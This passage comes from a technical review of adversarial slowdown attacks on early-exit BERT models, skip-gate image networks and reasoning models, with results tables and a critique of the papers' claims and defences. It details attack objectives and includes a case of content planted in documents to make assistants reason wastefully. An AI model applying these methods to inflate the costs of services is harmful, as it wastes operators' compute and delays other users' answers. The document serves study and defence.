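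For example, if a full network needs 100 units of computation and its adaptive version needs 50, an attack that raises the adaptive version to 92 has restored 42 of the 50 units saved, or 84%. Pan, Zheng and colleagues report in *GradAuto* that ILFO restored more than 84% of the computation saved by SkipNet, a network that skips layers, on CIFAR-10 and more than 81% on ImageNet.

SkipNet differs from an early-exit model in how it saves computation. It always gives its answer at the end, but a small gate before each layer determines whether that layer runs:

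xₗ₊₁ = gₗ · Fₗ(xₗ) + (1 − gₗ) · xₗ

Here xₗ is the input to layer l and Fₗ is the layer's computation. The gate gₗ is 1 if a small network's score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. When gₗ is 0, the layer is skipped and its input passes on unchanged. Each gate an attacker opens adds computation, even if an earlier gate stays closed. With early exits, by contrast, one confident classifier prevents all the later layers from running.

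Pan and colleagues found two reasons why a simple attack on the gates works badly. The gradients jump when a gate opens, which makes the search unstable, and a change that opens one gate can close another. Their attack corrects for both problems and, on average, restored all the computation the gates had saved. It worked on networks that skip whole layers and those that skip parts of a layer.

### DeepSloth

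In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) carried out what they believe was the first study of slowdown attacks on multi-exit networks. They tested three standard image networks with added exits (VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet) and MSDNet, an image network designed for early exit. Their changes to the images were about as small as those in *Triple Wins*.

To compare networks with different numbers of exits, Hong and colleagues introduced a score called efficacy. For every fraction c of the network's full cost, they counted the share F(c) of test images that had exited by then. Efficacy is the area under this curve:

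efficacy = ∫₀¹ F(c) dc

Suppose half of the images exit after 25% of the full computation and the other half run to the end. F(c) is 0 up to c = 0.25 and 0.5 from there to the end, so the area is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The average image uses 62.5% of the full computation, and 1 − 0.625 is also 0.375. Efficacy is therefore the average share of the full cost that early exits save. (Hong and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines, which can give a slightly different figure.)

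An efficacy of e corresponds to a speedup of about 1 / (1 − e) in FLOPs over running the same network to the end. By this definition, FastBERT has an efficacy of about 0.39 on Book Review at Speed 0.1 and 0.86 at Speed 0.8.

Hong and colleagues first tried attacks designed to cause wrong answers, including the average and max-average attacks from *Triple Wins*. These did not slow the networks down and often made them faster. Under the average attack on CIFAR-10, the efficacy of ResNet-56 rose from 0.52 to 0.82 while its accuracy fell from 87% to 1%. The altered images made the early exits produce wrong answers with high confidence, so the network stopped sooner.

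DeepSloth instead alters an image so that every early exit gives all the classes nearly equal probabilities, which prevents an exit whether the rule uses entropy or the top probability. These are the results when Hong and colleagues had set the thresholds to lose at most 5% of the network's accuracy:

| Network | Images | Efficacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.89 → 0.06 | 85% → 17% |
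| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 88% → 13% |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 → 0.01 | 87% → 12% |
| MSDNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 → 0.06 | 55% → 7% |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 → 0.00 | 57% → 2% |
| MobileNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 → 0.02 | 57% → 6% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack cut VGG-16's speedup from about 4.3 to almost none. Looser thresholds did not protect the networks. Even when Hong and colleagues let accuracy fall by up to 15% to allow earlier exits, efficacy under attack was at most 0.06.

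The loss of accuracy was a side effect, and an attacker can avoid it. When Hong and colleagues changed the attack to favour the correct class slightly, VGG-16 kept an accuracy of 81% on CIFAR-10 with an efficacy of 0.02. Users might then notice nothing, while the operator's model would run nearly all its layers on every image.

### When the attack is worth its cost

DeepSloth needs several forward and backward passes through the network to alter one image, which is more computation than the altered image causes the network to waste. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the attack unattractive, and they examine two situations in which it might still be worthwhile.

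In one setup, a small device runs the first part of a network and sends an image to a server only if the first exit is not confident. Sending an image to a nearby server and back takes an estimated 11 milliseconds. With MSDNet on CIFAR-10, only 5% of images needed the server, so the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, 67% did, for an average of 7.4 milliseconds. The DeepSloth attack raised these shares to 96% and 99.97%, which increased the average delay to about 11 milliseconds on both datasets.

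The delay therefore grew to about 20 times its original length on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 1.5 to 5 times, but that figure compares the added delay with the attacker's own time, about 2 milliseconds per image on a fast GPU. The large increase on CIFAR-10 comes from the network connection, which a BERT model running entirely on one server does not have between its layers.

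The attacker can also compute one alteration and add it to every image. This universal version was much weaker, lowering efficacy by 3% to 21% of its original value. Random noise lowered it by about 3% at most. Separate alterations for each class of image lowered it by 8% to 50%, but the attacker must know each image's class.

Attackers who don't know the model also lose much of the effect. Images altered to slow down an MSDNet lowered the efficacy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.63, while images altered to slow down VGG-16 lowered MSDNet's efficacy only from 0.89 to 0.87. When the attacker trained a copy of VGG-16 on a tenth of the original training images, efficacy fell to 0.66, and with half of them it fell to 0.45. DeepSloth images also affected SkipNet, which has no exit classifiers, reducing its computational savings from about 50% to 32%.

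The near-total loss of efficacy therefore applies when the attacker knows the model's parameters and alters each image individually. Attackers with less knowledge or effort removed some of the savings, but in many cases most remained. All these tests used images. Text is harder to alter gradually, but *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* finds that an attack with the same goal also works on BERT models with early exits.

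### Output length has a much higher limit

For models that generate text, the length of the output is another variable cost. If every token took the same amount of computation, the largest possible increase would be

maximum number of tokens / average number of tokens

An early-exit BERT can use at most 12 times its minimum computation. A text-generating model that usually writes 500 tokens but may write up to 32,000 can use 64 times its average, and possibly more because each new token also attends to all the earlier ones. The operator can lower the token limit, but some requests need long answers.

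The amount of computation varies more in reasoning models, which write intermediate steps before answering. These steps often take many more tokens than the answer, and the number depends on how difficult the problem appears. Researchers have tested how far an attacker can increase that number.

*ReasoningBomb* (2026) used short prompts that led ten models to produce an average of 18,759 tokens per request. On one of them, Nemotron, the average was about 32,500, close to the token limit, and varied by only about 1% between runs. Once a model reaches its limit, the limit alone determines how many tokens it produces. Engorgio, an older attack that requires access to a model's parameters, failed in the same test, where attackers could only send queries.

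The attacker doesn't have to be the person who sends the request. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots and coding assistants that read web pages, documents or code from other sources. They placed material in those sources that made the model reason at length about something unrelated before answering the user's question. Reasoning tokens rose 13-fold on FreshQA and 46-fold on SQuAD, two sets of factual questions, and the answers stayed correct. For MuSR, a set of multi-step problems, the abstract gives a 12-fold increase, although the paper elsewhere reports at most 11-fold for any of MuSR's three parts.

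The increase was up to 17-fold for coding assistants and up to 2.7-fold when the planted material was an image. Users may not notice, because providers often hide the reasoning and many charge a flat fee, which leaves the company running the application to pay for the extra tokens. Kumar and colleagues also found that newer models used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens, so longer reasoning and higher prices per token combine to increase the damage.

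A slowdown attack can waste far more money per query on a reasoning model than on BERT. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive reasoning models. At that price, a response of 18,759 tokens, the average in *ReasoningBomb*, would cost about $5. BERT costs about $0.52 per million queries. If an early-exit version normally uses a third of the layers, forcing a million queries through all of them adds about $0.35. An attacker would have to send more than 14 million such queries to waste as much money as one long response. For an early-exit BERT, the greater danger is that answers arrive late or that a server sized for the average workload runs out of capacity.

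## Slowdown attacks on early-exit BERT

DeepSloth removed nearly all the savings of early-exit image networks by changing pixel values slightly. Text is harder to alter this way, because words can't change by small amounts and one substitution can shift a classifier's probabilities a lot. Three papers from 2023 nevertheless describe attacks that slow early-exit BERT models by changing some words or letters in a text. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* presents WAFFLE, *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents SAME, and *SlowBERT* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents the third. Each paper claims to be the first to study the problem in language models.

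### Why a wrong answer is often a fast one

Ordinary text attacks are designed to cause wrong answers. They often produce a high-confidence wrong answer at an early exit, so the model still stops there, as Hong and colleagues found with images. A slowdown attack has to keep the predicted probabilities at every exit close to an even split between the classes.

On QQP, the word-swapping attack TextFooler lowered DeeBERT's accuracy from 92% to 67% but raised the model's efficacy, the share of computation that early exits save, from 0.36 to 0.40. Chen and colleagues found a much larger speedup with another ordinary attack, HotFlip. On QQP, a RoBERTa model with DeeBERT's exit rule normally ran 2.1 times as fast as the full model, measured in layers, and 6.5 times as fast under attack.

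Ordinary attacks do slow some models. In Coalson and colleagues' tests on QNLI, TextFooler barely changed DeeBERT's efficacy (0.35 to 0.33) but lowered PABEE's from 0.31 to 0.18 and PastFuture's from 0.50 to 0.19, possibly because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, which can leave the probabilities close to even. PABEE also needs several classifiers in a row to agree, and a text that changes the answer at only some exits breaks that agreement.

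### WAFFLE

WAFFLE uses the search procedure of an existing text attack but gives it a different goal. It scores each altered text x′ by how close the exit classifiers are to an even split:

s(x′) = Σᵢ [ 1 − ‖Fᵢ(x′) − u‖₁ / (N − 1) ]

Here Fᵢ(x′) is the set of probabilities at exit i, u gives all N classes the same probability, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. With two classes, probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) differ from (0.5, 0.5) by 0.4 for each class, or 0.8 in total, so the exit scores 0.2. With probabilities of (0.55, 0.45), it scores 0.9.

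The printed formula is a sum over the exits, although the paper says that the score lies between 0 and 1. With eleven exits, a sum could reach 11, so the authors probably meant an average. (Even an average can only reach 0 with two classes. With three, as in MNLI, a completely certain classifier scores 1/3.)

The average score can also be high when one exit is confident enough to stop inference. If ten exits give (0.5, 0.5) and one gives (0.99, 0.01), the average is 0.91, but the text still leaves at the confident exit.

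The search ranks words by how much removing each one raises the score. It then tries synonyms, starting with the highest-ranked word, and stops when the score reaches a target. It rejects substitutes that change the part of speech or, according to a separate language model, alter the meaning too much.

Coalson and colleagues built one version on TextFooler and another on A2T, a faster attack that uses gradients. They present the TextFooler version as black-box because it needs no gradients. But computing the score requires the probabilities at every exit, and a public service would normally return only one answer. The results below therefore assume an attacker with access to the model's internals.

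They attacked DeeBERT on BERT-base, and PABEE and PastFuture on ALBERT-base. PABEE's tests covered seven GLUE tasks, and those of the other two systems covered five each. These are the efficacies on the four tasks that all three share, using the TextFooler version, with accuracy for QNLI:

| System and model | RTE | MRPC | QQP | QNLI | QNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT, BERT | 0.34 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.36 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.10 | 88% → 62% |
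| PABEE, ALBERT | 0.24 → 0.09 | 0.32 → 0.08 | 0.37 → 0.17 | 0.31 → 0.06 | 91% → 51% |
| PastFuture, ALBERT | 0.51 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.15 | 0.52 → 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.07 | 92% → 58% |

On QNLI, the attack removed most of the savings from all three systems. It increased computation by about 38% for DeeBERT, 36% for PABEE and 86% for PastFuture, which normally saves the most. All three kept more of their savings on QQP. The A2T version of the attack was weaker and left the three systems with efficacies of 0.19, 0.23 and 0.33 on QNLI.

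Coalson and colleagues also timed DeeBERT on a V100 GPU. Across five tasks, the altered texts took 21% to 38% longer to process than the originals. On QNLI the increase was 25%, less than the increase in computation.

These inputs also make the model less accurate. PABEE's 51% accuracy on QNLI is about what guessing between two classes would achieve. Plain TextFooler lowered it to 33%, well below guessing, which fits the fact that TextFooler is designed to cause wrong answers, while the slowdown attack is designed to cause uncertain ones. A higher target score generally slowed the model more and reduced its accuracy further.

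### SAME

Low confidence does not necessarily slow PABEE. If every exit gives probabilities of (0.55, 0.45), they all choose the same class, and PABEE stops as soon as enough of them have agreed. SAME therefore has a second objective, to make neighbouring classifiers disagree. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, describes this as the addition that adapts the attack to patience-based models. The combined loss, which the attacker tries to lower, is

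L = Σᵢ wᵢ · [ λ · CE(Fᵢ, u) + (1 − λ) · CE(Fᵢ, hᵢ) ]

CE is the cross-entropy between a classifier's probabilities and a target. The target u is an even split across the classes, and hᵢ is a class that differs from the target at the previous exit. With two classes, the targets hᵢ alternate between A and B. λ balances the two objectives. The weights wᵢ change during the search to focus it on the exits that currently affect the text's depth.

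WAFFLE slowed PABEE without using a term for disagreement between classifiers. When probabilities are nearly even, small differences decide each classifier's answer, so the answers can vary from exit to exit. With PABEE's patience set to 6, a text can exit after layer 7 only if the first seven classifiers agree. If their answers were coin tosses, one text in 64 would exit there.

The disagreement term still appears to account for most of SAME's slowdown of PABEE. On SST-2, that term alone lowered a BERT model's speedup from 1.98 to 1.15, and the full attack lowered it to 1.08.

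SAME is a white-box attack. In the main tests, it could change at most 10% of the words in a text, by replacing whole words or altering characters. Chen and colleagues set each model's exit rule to lose at most 2% or 4% of its performance. The table gives the speedups in layers at the 2% setting, before and after the attack that replaces whole words. The MNLI column uses the set drawn from different sources than the training data.

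| Exit rule and model | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, BERT | 2.40 → 1.10 | 1.66 → 1.12 | 1.42 → 1.01 |
| Entropy, RoBERTa | 2.31 → 1.63 | 1.48 → 1.23 | 1.35 → 1.17 |
| Patience, BERT | 1.66 → 1.05 | 1.58 → 1.10 | 1.35 → 1.01 |
| Patience, ALBERT | 2.67 → 1.26 | 1.97 → 1.28 | 2.29 → 1.08 |

Across GLUE, SAME removed about 80% of the gain from early exits. The gain is the part of the speedup above 1, so a fall in speedup from 2.40 to 1.10 counts as a 93% loss. The same fall means that the average text uses 10.9 of the 12 layers instead of 5.0, which removes 84% of the layers saved. SAME's percentages therefore look somewhat larger than the loss of efficacy would for the same attack.

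*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* credits SAME with a slowdown of up to five times. The main results can't support that figure, because no model in them ran more than 3.56 times as fast as its full version before the attack.

RoBERTa kept about half of its gain on the three tasks in the table. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its longer pre-training on more text, but RoBERTa also splits words into tokens differently, and they did not test the two explanations separately. A deeper model gave little protection. On SST-2 and MNLI, SAME removed an average of 89% of the gain from the 24-layer BERT-large and 93% from standard-size models.

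A modified version of SAME also favours wrong answers. With the entropy rule on SST-2, SAME reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.9% to 63.5%, and the modified version reduced it to 24.1%, with a speedup of 1.10 in both cases. An attack can therefore both slow a model and mislead it, by keeping the early exits uncertain and making the last classifier give a wrong answer when no exit stops the computation.

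SAME also undermines PABEE's advantage against attacks that aim for wrong answers, which comes from requiring several classifiers to agree. When SAME prevents agreement, the prediction comes from the last layer alone. On SST-2, PABEE's accuracy on BERT fell to 64.2%, almost the same as with the entropy rule.

### SlowBERT

SlowBERT measures success by the depth at which a text leaves:

H = α · P − CE(F_P, u)

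P is the number of the exit where the text leaves, F_P is the set of probabilities at that exit, and α is a large number such as 100. If the model stops when the top probability exceeds 0.9, a text that leaves at exit 4 with a probability of 0.97 scores 398.2. Another version that leaves at the same exit with 0.91 scores 398.7, because it came closer to continuing. A version that reaches exit 5 scores 497.7 even if its probability there is 0.99. A text that leaves at a later exit always scores higher, and the second term ranks texts that leave at the same exit.

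Zhang and colleagues compared SlowBERT's goal with DeepSloth's goal of lowering confidence at all exits, using the same word search for both. On MRPC, using BERT with a patience of 5, DeepSloth's goal did not slow the model, as the average number of layers used per text went from 7.0 to 6.8. SlowBERT's goal raised the average to 11.4.

The attack also works when the attacker can't see where a text leaves, because response time reveals the approximate depth. In tests on ALBERT, estimates based on time identified almost every early exit correctly and more than 85% of the later ones. These are the average numbers of layers, first on normal texts, then under the white-box attack and the black-box attack:

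| Model and task | Probability above 0.9 | Patience of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, SST-2 | 1.9 → 9.0 / 8.8 | 6.4 → 10.9 / 10.5 |
| ALBERT, MRPC | 5.4 → 11.3 / 11.1 | 7.1 → 11.2 / 11.0 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 2.8 → 10.1 / 9.9 | 6.8 → 11.4 / 10.9 |
| BERT, MRPC | 7.8 → 11.8 / 11.6 | 7.0 → 11.4 / 11.0 |

The largest increase is for ALBERT on SST-2, where the white-box attack raised the number of layers used by a factor of 4.7 (the abstract gives a maximum of 4.57). That model normally uses fewer than two layers, so its layer count had the most room to grow. With a patience of 5, no model slowed by more than a factor of 1.7.

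The black-box attack did almost as well as the white-box one, though the test conditions probably favoured it. Zhang and colleagues ran the models on their own machine and do not mention network delays, other users or batches, all of which would make response times less informative. Their attacker also receives class probabilities, not just a label.

The search also takes a lot of computation. For ALBERT on SST-2 at the 0.9 threshold, the black-box attack needed 72 queries per text on average, and the finished text used about seven more layers than the original. Since each query runs at least one layer, the search alone makes the service do at least ten times the extra computation caused by submitting the finished text once.

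As with the other attacks, accuracy fell, by about 15 percentage points on average for ALBERT on MRPC and by about 20 to 25 points for the other three combinations of model and task.

None of the three papers tested FastBERT. Its exit rule is nearly the same as DeeBERT's, so similar attacks would probably work on it. However, its exit classifiers are larger and learn from the final classifier, so they could respond differently.

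### Are more complex exit rules easier to slow down?

Coalson and colleagues conclude that "the more complex a mechanism is, the more vulnerable it is". They rank PastFuture as the most vulnerable, then PABEE, then DeeBERT. Their main results don't isolate the effect of the exit rule, because DeeBERT ran on BERT and the other two on ALBERT, and because PastFuture saved much more computation before the attack.

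On the four tasks the systems share, efficacy fell by an average of 0.35 for PastFuture, 0.22 for DeeBERT and 0.21 for PABEE. PastFuture lost the most, but PABEE lost no more than the simpler DeeBERT. As a share of its original savings, PastFuture lost 69%, DeeBERT 63% and PABEE 68%, which are too close to support a ranking.

The appendix has a better comparison, with all three systems on BERT:

| System | RTE | Share lost | QQP | Share lost |
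|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | 0.32 → 0.11 | 66% | 0.32 → 0.18 | 44% |
| PABEE | 0.22 → 0.08 | 64% | 0.35 → 0.16 | 54% |
| PastFuture | 0.47 → 0.11 | 77% | 0.50 → 0.26 | 48% |

The models rank differently on RTE and QQP by the share of their savings that they lost. PastFuture again lost the most in absolute terms, but under attack it still saved as much computation as DeeBERT on RTE and more than either of the other models on QQP.

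The other papers don't support the claim either. Chen and colleagues call the entropy and patience rules equally vulnerable. With BERT as the underlying model, SAME's word replacements removed 90% of the gain from the entropy rule and 86% of the gain from the patience rule. Its character changes removed 88% and 78%, respectively.

In the SlowBERT tests, the two kinds of rule happened to use similar numbers of layers at some settings when there was no attack. With BERT on MRPC, the white-box attack raised the number of layers used from 6.6 to 11.4 at a probability threshold of 0.85, and from 7.0 to 11.4 at a patience of 5. With ALBERT on MRPC, it raised the number from 6.7 to 11.7 at a threshold of 0.95, and from 7.1 to 11.2 at a patience of 5.

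The evidence therefore suggests that the slowdown depends more on how much computation a model normally saves than on how complex its exit rule is. PastFuture may have an additional weakness, since plain TextFooler slowed it more than the other methods on QNLI, but only the WAFFLE paper tested PastFuture.

### Do the texts slow other models?

Coalson and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no access to the target and alters texts using a surrogate model trained on the same data. In the main paper, they report these results for the target's efficacy:

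| Difference between surrogate and target | RTE | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point only (PastFuture, BERT) | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.33 |
| Exit rule (PABEE to PastFuture, BERT) | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.38 |
| Underlying model (BERT to ALBERT, PABEE) | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.36 → 0.34 |

The attack kept much of its effect when the random start or exit rule changed, but almost none when the model changed from BERT to ALBERT. The full results are less clear-cut, as the target lost between 10% and 28% of its efficacy across the other combinations of exit rules, compared with 42% and 25% for the pair in the table.

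Texts crafted to slow BERT also slowed ALBERT more on other tasks. PABEE's efficacy on ALBERT fell from 0.28 to 0.16 on MNLI, from 0.32 to 0.22 on both MRPC and QNLI, and from 0.36 to 0.28 on SST-2. Plain TextFooler caused similar falls when it attacked PABEE on ALBERT directly, so some of the transferred effect may come from damaged text in general rather than from slowdown attacks specifically.

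Chen and colleagues also found that attacks partly transfer between models. Texts made to attack other models removed between 10% and 55% of the gain of BERT with the entropy rule on SST-2 and MNLI. Texts with altered characters transferred better to this target than texts with replaced words. TextBugger, an ordinary attack, removed about 40% of the gain on SST-2 when aimed directly at the same target.

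They conclude that texts transfer best between models with the same exit rule, but their figures better support Coalson and colleagues' view that the underlying model matters more. On SST-2, character changes made for BERT with the patience rule removed 50% of the gain from BERT with the entropy rule. Changes made for RoBERTa with the entropy rule removed only 36%.

An attacker could also add one fixed phrase to every text. To find one, Coalson and colleagues tried 1,000 random words at the start of SST-2 sentences. The most effective, "unable", lowered efficacy by 9%, or by 18% when repeated. WAFFLE lowers efficacy far more by altering each text separately. "Unable" has a negative meaning, so it may work partly by contradicting favourable reviews.

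### What the altered texts look like

Coalson and colleagues examined 100 texts that slowed DeeBERT on QQP. The changes broke subject-verb agreement in 84 of them and altered a name in 31. In one RTE example, "Mount Olympus towers" became "Install Olympus towers". With this and two other changes, the text exited PABEE at layer 12 instead of layer 8. The researchers suggest that such sentences differ from the text BERT learned from, which makes its classifiers less certain.

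The count of 84 does not establish that broken grammar causes the slowdown, because the paper gives no matching count for texts that failed to slow the model. It also reports that texts from the ordinary attacks contain very similar errors, although those attacks caused little slowdown. Bad grammar may help make a model uncertain, but the choice of words must determine whether it becomes uncertain or confidently wrong.

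Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a film review that turns from criticism to praise at the word "but". TextBugger misspells "deeper" in the second half and leaves "but" in place, so the model can still identify which half matters. SAME changes "but" to "bujt", which prevents the early layers from detecting the turn.

The papers report different but compatible results on whether changing more words causes more slowdown. In two samples of 100 texts each, Coalson and colleagues found no relationship between the share of words WAFFLE changed and the number of extra layers. With SAME, raising the limit on changed words from 3% to 10% increased the average loss of gain from 70% to 90% for BERT with the entropy rule. WAFFLE stops when it reaches its target score, so texts that are hard to slow down receive more changes, which could hide any relationship, whereas the SAME test raised the limit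 on the same texts.

Both results suggest that a few changes can be enough to slow the model, but a reader would notice many of them. One SlowBERT example turns "laced with humor" into "laecd with humod". On SST-2 with ALBERT, the average similarity in meaning between the original and altered texts ranged from 0.63 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. These errors matter less if the attacker writes the whole text.

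Some changes also make the accuracy figures hard to interpret. For CoLA, the grammar task, WAFFLE turned "I'll work on it if I can" into "I'll task on it if me can". The original label no longer fits, so a model that correctly calls the new sentence unacceptable counts as wrong.

### Other forms of the attack

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, published in September 2026, lists several related attacks. SPLAT is a black-box attack on multi-exit models, designed to be hard to notice. No-Skim targets language models that save computation by dropping tokens, and it increased their FLOPs by a factor of two to three without changing the answer. This shows that an attack can slow down a text model without reducing its accuracy. Attackers can also tamper with the training data of a multi-exit model, which builds the slowdown into the model and leaves nothing unusual in the input to detect.

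GateDrain applies the same idea to image systems in which a small device answers when its confidence is high and sends other images to a larger model on a server. By reducing the gap between the two highest probabilities, the attack raised the share of images sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. In a simulation of a server near full capacity, the slowest 1% of other users' requests took about ten times as long. An early-exit BERT split between a phone and a server would have a similar weakness, because every text that fails to exit on the phone adds to the server's queue.

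## Defences and what they cost

An operator can defeat any slowdown attack on an early-exit BERT by switching off the early exits, but this also gives up the saved computation. A defence is useful only if the model still exits early on ordinary texts and stays accurate. It also has to compete with static compression, because a six-layer model such as BERT-of-Theseus runs about twice as fast as BERT whatever text an attacker submits.

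### Adversarial training

For *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, Coalson and colleagues trained PABEE models on attacked texts. They altered 20% of the texts in each training batch, using either A2T, which aims for wrong answers, or the version of WAFFLE built on it. They then attacked the trained models with the stronger TextFooler version of WAFFLE. The table gives accuracy in per cent and efficacy, before and after that attack:

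| Altered training texts | Patience | RTE accuracy | RTE efficacy | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 79 → 57 | 0.24 → 0.09 | 93 → 50 | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| A2T | 6 | 81 → 60 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 92 → 59 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| WAFFLE | 6 | 78 → 56 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 92 → 61 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| A2T | 2 | 72 → 59 | 0.13 → 0.14 | 89 → 56 | 0.08 → 0.07 |
| WAFFLE | 2 | 53 → 53 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 90 → 57 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

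With a patience of 6, the adversarially trained models almost never exited early, so the attack could not slow them down any further. A 12-layer model that runs every text to the end still has an efficacy of about 0.04, because the efficacy curve joins its points with straight lines.

Lowering the patience to 2 should have made the models exit much sooner, but only the RTE model trained on WAFFLE texts did, with an efficacy of 0.65, or about 4.7 layers per text. Its accuracy was 53% on a two-class task. No attack changed either figure, so the model may have given almost every text the same answer.

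Training on ambiguous texts can delay a model's exits on ordinary ones, because an early exit classifier can't always tell the two apart. Suppose 80 ordinary reviews, 76 of them positive, look the same at layer 3 as 20 reviews altered to be ambiguous, 10 of them positive. Adding the altered reviews to the training data lowers the probability of "positive" that minimises the classifier's loss from 0.95 to 0.86. If the exit threshold is 0.9, all 100 reviews then continue to layer 4, including the 80 ordinary ones that would otherwise have exited. This training can also delay exits under PABEE's rule, because less certain classifiers change their answers more easily, and each change resets the count of agreements.

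This explanation fits the results at a patience of 6 better than those at 2. If the classifiers' answers were coin tosses, about 95% of texts would reach the last layer at a patience of 6, but only about 14% would at a patience of 2. But three of the four models used nearly all their layers at a patience of 2, so neighbouring classifiers must have disagreed more often than they would by chance. The paper does not explain this, and a fault in the training or evaluation may be the cause.

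Chen and colleagues had better results with SAME. They made one altered copy of every training text, trained new models on equal numbers of original and altered texts, and adjusted each exit rule until the model was as fast as the original on normal texts. They then attacked the new models with SAME again, so this was a test against an attacker who knows the defended model. These are the speedups in layers:

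| Model | DeeBERT, MRPC | PABEE, MRPC | DeeBERT, RTE | PABEE, RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 1.98 | 3.45 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 2.25 |
| Original, attacked | 1.09 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Trained on TextFooler texts, attacked | 1.39 | 2.30 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.58 |
| Trained on PWWS texts, attacked | 1.32 | 1.87 | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| Trained on SAME texts, attacked | 1.36 | 3.20 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.78 |

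(PWWS is another word-swapping attack that aims for wrong answers.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on SAME's own texts gives the best protection, but this conclusion depends on one result, PABEE on MRPC. In the other three columns, training on TextFooler texts worked slightly better.

Both teams tested PABEE with ALBERT on RTE, but they disagree about whether an adversarially trained model can still exit early. Chen and colleagues altered half of the training texts, while Coalson and colleagues altered a fifth. Chen and colleagues also do not report the accuracy of their retrained models, so some of these may have been fast but inaccurate after adjustment, like the model with 53% accuracy. Without accuracy figures, their result shows only that adversarial training can preserve some speed under attack.

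Hong and colleagues had already found that standard adversarial training did not adequately protect image networks against DeepSloth. That training uses images altered to cause wrong answers rather than uncertain ones, as does the training of the RDI-Nets in *Triple Wins*.

### Rewriting the input

Another defence is to repair a text before the model processes it. Coalson and colleagues gave ChatGPT texts that WAFFLE had altered, with the request "Can you fix all of these?", and ran the corrected versions through PastFuture. They used 50 texts from each of two tasks:

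| Task | Average exit layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 11.5 → 7.5 | 54% → 66% |
| QQP | 9.6 → 7.1 | 56% → 80% |

PastFuture's normal efficacy on the full test sets corresponds to about 6.5 layers on MNLI and 6.3 on QQP, so the rewriting recovered most of the lost speed. Accuracy remained well below the normal 86% and 92%, although 50 texts give only a rough estimate.

Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, barely helped. The paper reports that the average exit went from 9.6 to 9.5 on MNLI and stayed at 11.5 on QQP. These task labels seem to be swapped, because the ChatGPT test has the opposite starting values. WAFFLE's main results, in which PastFuture slowed down more on MNLI, also fit the labels in the ChatGPT test.

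Correcting the grammar with Grammarly barely reduced the slowdown, which is evidence against bad grammar being the cause. A grammar checker can leave a badly chosen synonym in place, while ChatGPT can replace it with the word the writer probably meant.

Such a rewrite takes far more computation than it saves. A text-generating model needs about two floating-point operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A 7-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 3.6 trillion operations to read a 128-token text and write a corrected copy. The four BERT layers saved on MNLI take about 7.2 billion, so the rewrite would use about 500 times as much computation as it saved.

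The operator also doesn't know which texts an attacker has altered, so it would have to rewrite all of them. If early exits normally save eight of BERT's twelve layers, a rewriting model of this kind with about 28 million parameters, a quarter of the size of BERT-base, would use up the whole saving. Rewriting therefore makes sense only if a large model already processes every text for some other reason.

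Rewriting the input can also change the model's answer. On CoLA, the grammar task, a program that corrects the grammar removes the errors the model is supposed to detect. Coalson and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows about the rewriting and searches for texts that still slow the model down afterwards.

### Detecting slow texts

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* warns that a monitor that checks only answer quality may miss a slowdown attack, because the answers can stay correct. The monitor would also need to use information such as timing or confidence. In an early-exit model, the simplest signal is the depth at which a text exits.

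Chen and colleagues did not propose a detector, but their results indicate how well one based on depth would work. They counted the texts that used at least 11 of the 12 layers in a BERT model with the entropy rule, before and after SAME's word replacements:

| Task | Normal texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.9% | 76.7% |
| MRPC | 20.3% | 94.6% |
| QNLI | 27.8% | 81.9% |
| RTE | 61.0% | 97.1% |

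An operator could flag every text that reaches layer 11. If 100 of 10,000 film reviews were attacks, this rule would catch about 77 of them and also flag 284 legitimate reviews. On RTE, it would flag most legitimate texts. The flag also comes too late to save the computation used to reach that layer.

Counting flags across many texts from one account works better. In 100 film reviews, an honest customer would average about 3 flags and an attacker about 77. An attacker who knows the rule can spread the texts over many accounts or mix them with easy ones. The attacker could also aim for an exit at layer 10, which would avoid the flag and still use twice as many layers as the model's normal average on SST-2.

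Kubaty and colleagues trained small networks to decide when an image classifier should stop. These networks might resist slowdown attacks better than a confidence threshold does, because they also stop on inputs that later layers are unlikely to classify correctly, and models misclassify many slowdown texts. However, Kubaty and colleagues measured only speed and accuracy on ordinary images, and an attacker who knew the stopping rule could try to mislead the small networks too.

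### Limiting the depth

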